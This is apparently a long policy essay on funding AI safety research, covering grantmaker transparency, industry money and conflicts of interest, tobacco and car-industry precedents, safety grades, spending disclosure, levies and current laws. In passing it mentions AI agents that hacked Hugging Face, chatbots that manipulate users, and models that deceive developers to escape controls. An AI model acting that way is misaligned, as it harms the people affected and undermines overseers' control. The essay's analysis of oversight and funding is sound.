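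When a funder publishes its reasons, outsiders can look for mistakes. The Long-Term Future Fund, a small grantmaker that closed in 2026, used to do this well. *The Grant Decision Boundary* described applications close to the fund's cut-off, such as a $105,000 stipend for ten months' work on standards for screening DNA orders. Borderline cases are more informative than successes because they show what trade-offs a funder would make. But publishing takes time, and the fund's last detailed report covered grants up to March 2024. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has promised quarterly reports.

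Reviews a few years later would be even more useful if the grantmaker had written down a prediction at the start. Suppose Coefficient's grantmakers each estimated the probability that a project would produce a method that a developer adopts within two years. If they said 40 per cent for each of 50 projects and only five succeeded, Coefficient would know that they were far too hopeful, and perhaps whose predictions to trust more. The review should also include a sample of rejected applications, because a funder that looks only at its own grantees can't find out which good projects it turned down.

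Prizes for finished work remove most of the need to predict how a project will turn out. The Corrigibility Research Fund supports research on AI systems that let people correct them or shut them down. In its first round, it gave $132,000 in grants to eight of more than 100 applicants. Manifund reports that the fund has separately paid $75,000 in prizes for existing work. On a larger scale, SFF is offering between $5 million and $20 million for starting inspections in which AI companies check one another's security under independent supervision.

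Finished research is easier to judge than a proposal, because a judge can read the paper, run its code and see whether anyone has used it. But someone has to pay for the work before it can win a prize. If a study costs $50,000 and has a one in ten chance of winning, the prize must exceed $500,000 to be worth pursuing for the money, and even then only for people who can afford to lose nine times out of ten. Prizes therefore suit researchers with salaries or savings, including those at AI companies, while a newcomer with a good idea but no savings needs a grant.

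## Accepting industry money without giving industry control

Some of the money for these grants comes from AI companies or their shareholders. A donor can influence research without changing the results, for example by leaving a topic out of the call for proposals or by not renewing a critic's grant. A fund that accepts this money therefore needs a safeguard at every stage of a grant.

### Six ways to steer research

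| Stage | How a payer could steer | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the call | Leave out topics that could embarrass it, or exclude some applicants | People with no stake in the payer write the call, invite comments on a draft and publish the topics they rejected |
| Choice of reviewers | Suggest people who share its outlook or hope to work for it | The fund's own staff choose reviewers, who declare jobs, shares and recent payments |
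| Choice of projects | Score, veto or earmark | The money goes into a common pot, and the payer gives up any right to score before applications open |
| Access to models | Admit friendly researchers, or withdraw access halfway through | A written promise of access for the whole project, on the same terms for every grantee |
| Right to publish | Demand approval, or delay an unwelcome paper | The contract guarantees publication after a fixed period for fixing security flaws |
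| Renewal | Drop critics | Grants last several years, and someone other than the payer decides on renewal and gives reasons |

The wording of a call for proposals is the hardest of these to police, because nobody sees the proposals it discouraged. Mercor, which supplies AI developers with training data, is giving $5 million for safety research. Manifund reports that small startups can apply only if they "do not sell AI training data", which excludes Mercor's competitors. That rule is fairly harmless, but it shows how a commercial concern can shape a grant programme before anyone applies.

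The 14 grants in OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) are a subtler case. They fund independent organisations to test, challenge and build on proposals that OpenAI published in April. OpenAI deserves some credit for paying people to challenge its proposals, but even a grantee who rejects all of them is working on questions that OpenAI chose.

A company can still control researchers' access when someone else funds them. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company brought in Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers worked on OpenAI's premises for six days, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Redwood's $36 million grant came from Coefficient Giving, so OpenAI couldn't threaten its budget, but OpenAI could still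 decide whom to let in.

A company does have one good reason to see a paper early, which is that the paper might describe a weakness criminals could use. Security researchers often give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing, and a grant contract could set the same limit.

A funder can influence research without threatening to withhold renewal, because a researcher whose only grant runs out next year can guess which findings would make the funder less enthusiastic about renewing it.

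### The Alignment Project

OpenAI gave £5.6 million to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s pooled fund. This is about a fifth of the fund's £27 million total and almost half of the £12 million in new money that AISI announced with the first 60 grants. OpenAI says its money doesn't influence the existing selection process and only increases the number of "already-vetted, high-quality projects" the fund can support. Yet under AISI's guidance, each funder can score proposals by its own criteria.

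OpenAI almost certainly didn't word the first call or choose its reviewers, because AISI wrote the guidance before OpenAI joined, and OpenAI's money went to proposals that experts had already reviewed. It is unclear who decided which extra proposals the £5.6 million would pay for. If AISI went further down its own ranking, OpenAI had no influence. If OpenAI saw the list and said which proposals it liked, it could have steered the money without changing the process.

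The scoring rule matters more for Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, which were partners when the first call opened. Under the guidance, either could have scored applications throughout that round, though AISI hasn't said whether they did. The guidance also allows AISI and its partners to remove applicants who fail due diligence checks, and applications from companies are subject to extra terms that the partners require. These may be routine legal precautions, but they give the partners two more ways to influence who gets money.

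Grantees do have some protection. Because AISI's own team checks the final reports, a researcher who criticises OpenAI doesn't need OpenAI's approval to complete the project. The guidance doesn't mention conflicts of interest, the right to publish or renewal. The funding agreement may cover these, but applicants receive it only after winning a grant.

AISI isn't perfectly neutral either, because it relies on the same companies to let it test their models before release. A fund inside AISI might hesitate to support research that would damage those relationships, even if no company asked it to hold back.

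If the scoring rule still applies in the second round, OpenAI and Microsoft could use it from the start. AISI could settle most of the doubt by publishing which contributors scored proposals, by what criteria, and how many decisions their scores changed. Dropping the rule would be simpler still, and a company that says it doesn't want to influence selection would lose nothing.

### The AI Safety Fund

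The AI Safety Fund was first administered by an outside nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, which served as a buffer between the companies and the researchers. But Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and since then the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, has managed the fund directly, according to Manifund. The latest grantees, announced that December, were therefore the first announced under the Forum's management, though the selection may have begun earlier.

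In *The case for independent AI safety funding*, published soon after the fund started, the competing funder ARM Fund objects that the fund concentrated on red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its faults) and tests for dangerous capabilities, both of which suit the large developers. ARM Fund lists alignment theory, adversarial robustness and interpretability on small models as work that industry neglected.

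This is weak evidence of steering. The ARM Fund was itself asking for donations, and the independent experts whom O'Brien and colleagues surveyed also gave high ratings to tests for dangerous capabilities. The AI Safety Fund didn't keep strictly to those topics either, since it later made a grant for overseeing networks of agents.

The remaining money will go to narrowly defined projects on "urgent bottlenecks". The loss of Meridian makes it harder to trust decisions about what is urgent. The Forum could ask a panel without company staff to choose the topics and winners, and publish the panel's reasons. But so little money is left that this lesson will probably be more useful in designing the next industry fund, which should have a plan for replacing its administrator.

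### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's value. If a safety finding reduced the value of the Foundation's roughly $167 billion stake by 1 per cent, it would lose about $1.67 billion, almost 13 times the $130 million in AI resilience grants it was finalising in June 2026. The Foundation and the company also had almost the same board members when OpenAI restructured in 2025.

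None of this proves that the Foundation would avoid funding a critic. It also appoints the company's directors, so it could act on a bad finding in ways an ordinary shareholder couldn't. Zaremba, who runs the resilience programme, calls for independent institutions to evaluate model safety. But outsiders can judge whether the Foundation funds such institutions only if it names the recipients.

In June, Zaremba said that the grants would "be shared publicly soon". In early November, no headline on the OpenAI Foundation's news page announced them. The Foundation has been more open about other programmes. In September, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) named some of the projects that would share more than $125 million for life science data. Two weeks later, *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) listed all 163 nonprofits that would share $50 million.

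The delay may be innocent, since contracts take time and some biosecurity grantees might need secrecy. But that wouldn't justify withholding the names of groups that study model safety, because they are the recipients most likely to test OpenAI's products. Researchers also can't apply for this money, so they can't find out what the Foundation would refuse.

Under *Supporting Communities*, grants are unrestricted, and grantees may choose any AI tool or none. The Foundation could build on this precedent by promising its safety grantees that they may test OpenAI's models and publish whatever they find without risking the rest of their grant. A stronger safeguard would be to give a single large sum to a fund whose trustees have no ties to OpenAI.

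### Donors who own shares in developers

Many private donors invested in the companies whose risks they now pay people to study. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic) also invested. Funds linked to these four investors account for about two thirds of the private money expected for AI safety in 2026, and most of that comes through Coefficient.

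It isn't clear how much Anthropic stock Tallinn and Moskovitz each still hold. Tallinn was among the early investors who stood to gain from the company's IPO, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. Moskovitz reportedly moved Anthropic shares into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025. That would stop him from spending the proceeds on himself, but he could still care what the shares are worth. Most of his fortune comes from Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, also builds AI models.

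Even a tiny stake in Anthropic is now very large by the standards of AI safety funding. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November, the Associated Press reported. A 0.1 per cent stake would be worth about $1.75 billion, about 28 times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its 2026 main round.

A stake doesn't determine what a donor funds. Tallinn's stated priorities include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches, which would probably make his shares less valuable. But a donor could favour Anthropic without noticing it, for example by finding its approach to interpretability unusually promising. Tallinn and Moskovitz could help by publishing the rough size of their holdings and staying out of decisions about grants for research that would examine Anthropic.

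Jobs and family ties can matter as much as shares. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Fortune (2025) reports that Open Philanthropy's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, served on OpenAI's board until 2021 and later went to work for Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained his own move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*.

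Coefficient Giving tells staff to disclose any gift worth more than $50 that they can't politely refuse, and to get approval before accepting outside pay. These are smaller temptations than a future job with an AI developer. A funder could require staff to report job talks with a developer at once and to hand over responsibility for any grants that affect that developer.

### Gifts from founders and staff

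*How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) predicts that the flotations of Anthropic and OpenAI will create the world's largest charitable organisations. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe put the combined philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees at roughly $370 billion. If they gave away a tenth of that each year, and only 5 per cent of the gifts went to AI safety, private funding for the field would roughly double.

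Employees have also made pledges. One commenter on Carlsmith's post had made a legally binding promise to give half of their equity to charity, the most that their employer would match, and expected to donate most of the rest. Such pledges greatly reduce what a person gains from a rising share price, but a conflict remains because the donor still wants the gift to be large and may choose who receives it. A researcher hoping to receive part of the gift has the same reason to want the company to do well.

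The Next Web also warns that the budget for scrutinising AI will rise and fall with the value of AI companies. If their shares lost half their value, a foundation that gives away a tenth of its assets each year would have to halve its grants. Developers might be cutting their own safety teams at the same time. Selling the shares early and diversifying would solve this problem and most of the conflict of interest, but the foundation would miss any further rise in the share price, which some donors will find hard to accept.

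Anthropic, by contrast, has kept control of its own gift. Its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5 per cent of the company's shares, subject to stockholders' approval, to a fund that the company wholly owns. Its board may add 2 per cent for every 50 per cent that the company's value rises above a baseline. After the first such rise, the fund could hold 7 per cent of a company worth 50 per cent more, which would more than double the value of its assets. Anthropic has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political giving, but it controls everything else the fund does.

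The fund may not pay for much safety research anyway. Anthropic says it keeps that research inside the company because the work has both a public benefit and "for-profit value". This frank account of why developers do safety research supports the case for outside funding of research that has no for-profit value.

### Refusing the money or passing it on

Coefficient wants to be able to invest in for-profit companies that do important safety work. In October 2026 it adopted a rule meant to keep its work on AI policy credibly independent when it does so. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) explains that Coefficient will by default donate any resulting shares to the charity immediately. Neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, would then keep a financial interest in the companies.

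This removes the obvious conflict, but Coefficient also funds mosquito nets. In August it supplied $212 million of a $276 million grant to the Against Malaria Foundation, its largest ever (Coefficient Giving, 2026). If Coefficient planned to give another $200 million and the Foundation then sold donated AI shares for $100 million, Coefficient could halve its own gift without leaving the charity worse off. It would then have $100 million to spend elsewhere, and so would still benefit from the shares.

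There is little sign that Coefficient intends this. The Against Malaria Foundation says it could use $4–5 billion in new funding over six years, so it has room for both kinds of gift. Coefficient and Good Ventures have also promised an extra $2 billion for malaria in 2027 and 2028 (Reid 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*). Fixing the amount in advance makes it harder to cut later, though the promise is to malaria work in general, not to this charity specifically.

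The rule is therefore good for the investments it covers, but it doesn't seem to cover the Anthropic shares Moskovitz bought years earlier or his Facebook fortune.

Under a stricter rule, the Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, or from governments and political parties active in AI policy, Manifund reports. It has well over a dozen donors, and none dominates. A developer therefore can't put Astralis at risk by withdrawing a gift, and the foundation's plan to raise around $100 million this year suggests that a fund can grow quite large without such gifts.

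But the rule concerns where donors work more than what they own. As Manifund describes it, the rule would exclude a junior engineer at Anthropic but not an outside investor with a billion dollars in Anthropic shares, even though the investor has a larger stake. Astralis could close this gap by asking large donors to declare their holdings.

Grantees have a similar problem. The research nonprofit FAR.AI says in *We are committed to transparency* that it relies on philanthropic funding to stay independent. Such funding protects its independence less if most philanthropists get their money from AI companies.

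### Carmakers and cigarette makers

Two older institutions show how differently industry funding can turn out. In 1954, after experiments linked tobacco tar to cancer in mice, the cigarette companies announced a research body that later became the Council for Tobacco Research. In 1980, the US Environmental Protection Agency and the carmakers set up the Health Effects Institute to study what vehicle exhaust does to people.

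| | Health Effects Institute | Council for Tobacco Research |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid | Carmakers and the government, traditionally half each | Cigarette companies |
| What it studied | The health effects of exhaust and other air pollution | Largely the basic biology of disease, often with little connection to smoking |
| Who chose projects | A committee of scientists independent of the sponsors | A scientific board for ordinary grants, and industry lawyers for "special projects" |
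| Who checked results | A second scientific committee, which publishes its own commentary | No comparable committee |
| Publication | The Institute publishes all results, whomever they suit | Ordinary grantees could publish |
| Public role | Takes no position on policy | Companies cited its work as proof that the science was unsettled |

The Institute's biggest test came in the 1990s. A Harvard study of six American cities had found that death rates were 26 per cent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one. Industry groups demanded the underlying data, which the researchers had promised to keep confidential. Both sides accepted the Institute as a referee, and it chose a new team led by the statistician Daniel Krewski. In 2000 the team largely confirmed the original result, which helped justify rules that cost carmakers money.

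The Institute has also published findings that were inconvenient for the government. In 2002, researchers it funded discovered that a setting in their statistical software had exaggerated the effect of daily pollution on deaths. Correcting the setting reduced their estimate by about a third, and the Institute published the revised analyses.

The tobacco council had some of the same safeguards, including a board of respectable scientists and freedom to publish. When Michael Cummings and colleagues (1991) surveyed scientists with grants from the council, over 90 per cent of those who replied believed that smoking was addictive and caused serious disease. The companies didn't need to change these scientists' minds, because they could pay honest people to study something else and then point to the research as a sign of good faith.

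The lawyers' special projects were a second way to bypass the scientific board. Lisa Bero and colleagues (1995), working from internal documents, found that lawyers chose research for its usefulness in court and in politics. A fund with an excellent review panel can therefore still fail if the funder keeps a way to approve projects without the panel.

The most important difference was probably that the Environmental Protection Agency also paid. It had to set pollution standards, so it had no use for decades of research that avoided exhaust. The agency had its own bias towards results that supported its rules, but the carmakers had a reason to watch for that. The second scientific committee mattered too, because it gave readers an opinion from people who hadn't chosen the project.

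Two cases aren't enough to prove which feature caused the outcomes, and the industries also differed. Carmakers could build cleaner engines and keep selling cars, but cigarette companies had no safe cigarette to sell. AI developers are closer to carmakers when the problem is an agent that deletes a customer's files. They may be closer to cigarette companies when the same feature harms users and keeps them coming back.

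By this comparison, the Alignment Project has the most valuable feature: a public body that runs the fund and wants useful answers. It should copy the rule that keeps sponsors out of project selection and add a separate panel to comment on the results. An industry association now runs the AI Safety Fund without a government partner, so the fund is less protected from industry control, though nobody has shown that its purpose resembles the tobacco council's.

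### The cost of refusing

A fund that refuses all industry money leaves some useful work undone. The £5.6 million from OpenAI is enough for at least five of the Alignment Project's largest typical grants, or many more small ones. If the researchers it funds would otherwise work on something unrelated to AI safety, and they can publish freely, safety research on a somewhat biased choice of topics is better than none. Refusing access to a company's models would prevent even more useful work than refusing its money.

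This argument is weaker when the money draws people away from more valuable work. Suppose a company pays 20 researchers to work on alignment theory, and each produces one unit of benefit. If 12 of them would otherwise have studied chatbots that manipulate their users, producing two units each, the field gains 20 units and loses 24. It would break even if 10 of them had been diverted. A fund could estimate the number diverted by asking applicants what they would do without the grant.

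Company money would be better placed in a fund that also pays for research the company may not welcome, with people outside the company choosing the topics. Accepting the money only for topics that can't hurt the company would avoid awkward conflicts, but it would repeat the tobacco council's pattern of spending mostly on harmless questions.

Some companies would refuse to contribute on those terms, but in most cases the loss would be small, at least for now. Coefficient's expected commitments for this year are well over 100 times OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project, so a donor could replace a lost contribution of that size if the research was good. A fund should find out whether another donor would do so before it accepts a company's conditions.

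When testing a developer's own models, researchers may do best to get access from the company and money from someone else, as Redwood did in the Hugging Face investigation. Before anything goes wrong, the developer should agree to the terms, including who may come in, how long they may stay and what they may publish. After an incident, the company has much more to hide and the researchers have little time to negotiate.

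## Applying external standards to private developers

AI developers can refuse to join a pooled fund or to let a university study their models. OpenAI faced no penalty for failing to give its superalignment team the promised 20 per cent of its computing power. Outsiders who don't want to rely on goodwill can grade developers publicly, require them to disclose their safety spending or give researchers access to their systems, set a minimum safety budget, or charge a levy. Public grades are the least coercive option because they need no law, and a levy is the most coercive.

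### Outside grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, grades the leading AI companies twice a year. For the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Two of the indicators, both in the existential safety domain, concern research. One counts a company's publications on preventing extreme risks, and the other covers the money, mentoring and model access the company gives outside researchers.

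| Company | Overall grade | Existential safety | Safety publications, 2023 to May 2026 | Funding or credits for outside researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | D+ | 46 | Paid fellowships; model credits, usually $1,000 |
| OpenAI | C | D+ | 28 | $7.5M to the Alignment Project; credits up to $1,000 |
| Google DeepMind | C | D | 40 | A fund of $5–15M a year |
| Meta | D+ | F | 9 | None found |
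| Alibaba Cloud | D− | F | 4 | None found |
| Z.ai | D− | F | 0 | None found |
| xAI | F | F | 0 | None found |
| DeepSeek | F | F | 0 | None found |
| Mistral | F | F | 0 | None found |

Research has little effect on the overall grade. The reviewers choose their own weights, but if they weighted all indicators in a domain equally, the two research indicators would make up half of one of the six domains, or a twelfth of the total. Raising both from F to A would then add a third of a grade point, about the difference between C and C+. Meta, with nine publications, and Mistral, with none, both got an F for existential safety.

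Nobody enforces the grades, so a low one harms only a company's reputation. A company could improve its research record at little expense by splitting one study into three papers or handing out hundreds of $1,000 credits. Signs of this would include papers that repeat one another, papers that nobody builds on, or a safety staff that doesn't grow. The Index excludes model cards and papers on hallucinations, which prevents some padding. But like *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, it counts a minor paper the same as a major one.

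The institute also relies mostly on public information and has to assume that companies' official statements are true. For example, it took the figure for DeepMind's fund from a third-party directory of grants.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models openly. Outsiders can't easily test either complaint, because the institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential. It could publish the grades without names, which would at least show how far the reviewers disagreed.

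There is little sign yet that the grades change what companies do. Of the eight companies also graded in winter 2025, one improved, four got worse and three stayed the same. Four companies, including the top three, weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey is influencing discussions inside the companies, and five of the nine answered it. That suggests they care about their grades, but it doesn't show that they have changed their research.

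### Disclosure of spending

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes figures that no developer had given before, among them how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 per cent of its research computing from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

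One week is a small sample, and the categories are loose. The economist Li Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that Anthropic relied on best-effort labels. The company said in its stock-market filing that it plans computing "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". An auditor would therefore have no proper accounts to check.

The 6 per cent still allows a very rough estimate in dollars. According to Gan, Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, and at least 73 per cent of its computing spending in the first half of the year was not for serving paying customers. If 6 per cent of that non-customer spending went to safety, the total would be about $240 million a quarter, or nearly $1 billion a year. The true figure could be much lower, because the 73 per cent also includes free users and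 internal use of its models. Even half of that estimate would exceed what any donor except Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

A disclosure law could require every large developer to report this figure each year, in money and computing power, for each area of research. A financial regulator could enforce the law for listed companies, much as it enforces other reporting rules, and auditors could check samples of the underlying work. Outside funders would then be less likely to pay for research that companies have already done in secret.

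A company could meet this requirement by relabelling product work as safety. To make that harder, the law could require companies to report separate totals for work done only for safety and work that also improves products. If a company changed its definition of safety work, it would have to recalculate the totals for earlier years, as companies often do when they change accounting policies. A sudden rise in safety spending with no new projects or staff would then be easy to spot.

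Disclosure doesn't oblige anyone to do more research, but making it compulsory matters because a company that discloses voluntarily can stop when the numbers become embarrassing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the transparency of large general-purpose models declined in 2025 after improving the year before.

### Access and legal protection

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues call on regulators to give outside auditors access to models' inner workings from the start of development. They say auditors should also be able to work on the company's premises and retrain the models to see what they can be made to do.

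METR's work at Anthropic shows how much outside scrutiny a company can allow voluntarily and how it can limit that scrutiny. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR received internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. But Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR kept the right to disclose the removals and to say whether its conclusions depended on the missing evidence, but readers can't assess that evidence themselves.

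European law offers a stronger model. Under the Digital Services Act, academics who want data from the largest online platforms can apply to a national regulator. If the regulator finds that they are independent of commercial interests, the platform must supply the data, though it can ask for changes to protect trade secrets. A similar rule for chatbots would help researchers study whether chatbots manipulate users, because the developer would no longer choose who got the conversation logs.

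Outsiders who test a model without permission need legal protection too. Many developers' terms forbid bypassing a model's safeguards, so researchers who try may lose their accounts or fear a lawsuit. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2024) asks companies to promise not to punish researchers who test in good faith and report flaws responsibly. California's SB 53, the main American state law on frontier AI, protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks and requires an anonymous reporting channel that gives those who use it monthly updates. It gives outside researchers no comparable protection.

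A developer could comply with an access rule and still hinder research by approving applications slowly, offering an old version of the model or allowing too few queries for a proper experiment. The regulator could publish a log of applications, waiting times, refusals and model versions. Anyone could then see if critics waited nine months while friendly researchers waited two weeks.

### A minimum safety budget

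In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Bengio and colleagues ask large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. They present this as a request rather than a draft law, and don't say who would verify the spending.

The definition of safety would decide who passed. This invented developer has a research budget of $10 billion, so it would need to spend $3.33 billion on safety:

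| Activity | Spending |
|---|---|
| Training models with human feedback | $2.6B |
| Interpretability, control and tests for dangerous abilities | $0.9B |
| All other research | $6.5B |

For the same research work, the developer's safety spending is $3.5 billion, or 35 per cent, if all human-feedback training counts as safety, 22 per cent if half of it counts, and 9 per cent if none does. The developer meets the standard in the first case and falls $2.43 billion short in the last.

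The developer could also shrink the budget the floor applies to. If it moved $7.3 billion of model training from "research" to "product development", the remaining research budget would be $2.7 billion, and its $0.9 billion of safety work would be exactly a third of that. A regulator would see reported research spending collapse at a company that was still releasing better models.

A developer that tried in good faith to fill the $2.43 billion gap at once couldn't spend the money well, because there aren't enough experienced researchers. The gap is more than all private donors together expect to commit to the field in 2026. The developer would probably hire many researchers from universities and nonprofits, so a spending floor that rose gradually would do less damage.

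In *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), the forecasting group AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could tell safety research from capability research, because most projects are a mixture of both. It proposes that companies set aside a minimum amount of computing power for safety research, with the requirement enforced through publication. Companies would publish the results of everything they ran on this allocation, and nearly all the code, or they could donate the computing power to safety nonprofits. A company that used the allocation to improve its products would pay for all of the work but share the benefit with its competitors.

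This is a clever answer to relabelling, but it doesn't make the research useful. A company could rerun old safety tests thousands of times and publish every result. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a company might also keep its best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them. The findings might then not apply to its real models. An independent panel could read a random sample of the published work each year and report how much of it addressed a question that someone had raised. Requiring companies to donate part of the allocation would avoid more of this waste, since the recipients would choose the experiments.

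The AI Futures Project suggests that companies start by devoting 5 per cent of all their computing power to safety, a share low enough to do little harm if wasted, and later raise it to perhaps 25 per cent. Gan's simulation supports the opposite order. It uses the project's example of an 18-month period of very rapid progress with a 75 per cent chance that people lose control of AI. Raising safety's share from 5 to 14.8 per cent throughout, at a loss to customers, reduces that chance to 58 per cent. Raising it to 25.8 per cent early on and then returning it to 5 per cent reduces the chance to 52 per cent for the same loss to customers, because early discoveries have longer to prevent harm.

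Those percentages depend on assumptions that nobody can test, but the argument about timing is plausible without them. In both works, the dangerous period begins when AI can do all of a company's programming, so a government could start cautiously by trying a 5 per cent floor before then and have a higher one ready.

Gan also asked what a regulator would most need to know before setting such a rule. In the baseline case, a fixed rule could at worst leave risk 5.9 percentage points higher than a well-informed regulator could have achieved. Knowing in advance whether safety work also advances capabilities would remove that gap, but knowing whether safety research was unproductive wouldn't reduce it. If that is right, auditors should spend more of their time checking for hidden capability work than measuring how productive each safety project is.

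A floor also leaves open whether the company should serve fewer customers or do less capability research. Gan thinks Anthropic's accounts are a reason to cut capability research, since paying customers already get such a small share. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* proposes a conditional version, in which the government would encourage companies to move resources from automated AI research to safety or new applications only after a specified danger threshold is crossed. This would divert no resources if the danger never appeared, but the safety research could start rather late.

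### A levy on revenue

A levy takes the choice of research away from developers altogether. Britain introduced one for gambling operators in April 2025. Operators used to give money voluntarily for research, prevention and treatment, and some paid as little as £1 because the rules set no minimum. They must now pay between 0.1 and 1.1 per cent of what they keep from customers' stakes after paying out winnings. The rate depends on the type of gambling, and online operators generally pay the most.

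The Gambling Commission collects the levy. Half goes to treatment, 30 per cent to prevention and 20 per cent to research, mainly through UK Research and Innovation, the country's largest public research funder. Operators have no say in which studies the levy supports. The government expected it to raise about £100 million a year, which would mean about £20 million for research.

AI companies' revenue is much larger. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of $100 billion by July. If revenue stayed at that level, a 0.5 per cent levy would raise $500 million a year and a 1 per cent levy would raise $1 billion.

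If the 1 per cent levy went entirely to research, it would roughly match what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. If only 20 per cent of it did, as in Britain, research would receive $200 million, still more than twice AISI's planned annual budget.

A company has to pay a levy in money, so it can't satisfy it with worthless research, but it can try to reduce the revenue the levy applies to. Google sells AI as part of its search and office products, so someone would have to decide how much of a subscription is AI revenue. A smaller developer could sell its models through a cloud company and report only its own share of the revenue. The tax authority could compare what a company declares for the levy with the AI revenue it advertises to investors.

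Developers might also cut their own safety research to recover the cost. If they cut 40 cents for every dollar they paid, a $1 billion levy would add only $600 million to the field. Letting them deduct their own safety spending from the levy would bring back all the disputes about definitions, though it might seem fair.

A levy on developers' revenue raises less when sales fall, so a research body that relied on it might hesitate to recommend anything that would hurt sales. However, revenue is probably a steadier source of funding than donors' AI shares, whose price can fall by a quarter in a few weeks. A larger weakness is that revenue doesn't measure danger, so a company that gives a powerful model away might owe almost nothing.

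### What the law requires now

None of the main laws in force or about to take effect specifies which safety research a developer must do or how much it must spend on it. They mostly require developers to plan for severe risks and publish the plan, an approach that CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes as an emerging consensus. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, traces the American version partly to the controversy over SB 1047, an earlier California bill. State legislators then moved away from liability and towards transparency.

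California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, issue a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements. A company can comply with both laws by running known tests and describing them well, without trying to discover anything new.

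These laws also concern only very large disasters. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that both require the deaths, injuries or damage to come from a single incident. California's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that slowly made millions of people dependent on it would fall outside the definition, so the law gives its maker no new reason to study the problem.

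Developers must report some cases in which a model deceives them to escape their controls, which gives them a reason to improve their detection methods. But a company can also avoid reporting by not looking for such cases. California partly addresses this by not requiring developers to report deception that appears in tests designed to provoke it.

The European Union comes closest to regulating the resources developers devote to safety. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and they can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter promise appropriate staff, money and computing power for the people who manage those risks. They also agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their models after release and not to retaliate against those who follow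 agreed rules. However, the code doesn't set a minimum amount of resources, and the promise to provide them covers risks from the company's own models rather than research for everyone's benefit.

US federal policy relies more on promises. Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, committing to monitor their models and let independent auditors assess their controls. Gan points out that the accord sets aside no computing power for safety research.

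### Three proposals in Congress

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three larger proposals that Congress was considering by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate frontier models and block dangerous ones. None of the powers Transformer describes would let officials set a developer's research priorities, but each proposal could influence those priorities indirectly.

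| Proposal | Distinctive power | Research it might encourage |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations and blocking of dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Whatever evaluators ask about |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release of an advanced model | Evidence that a new model is safe enough to approve |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for models' unintended actions; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Control and monitoring of agents |

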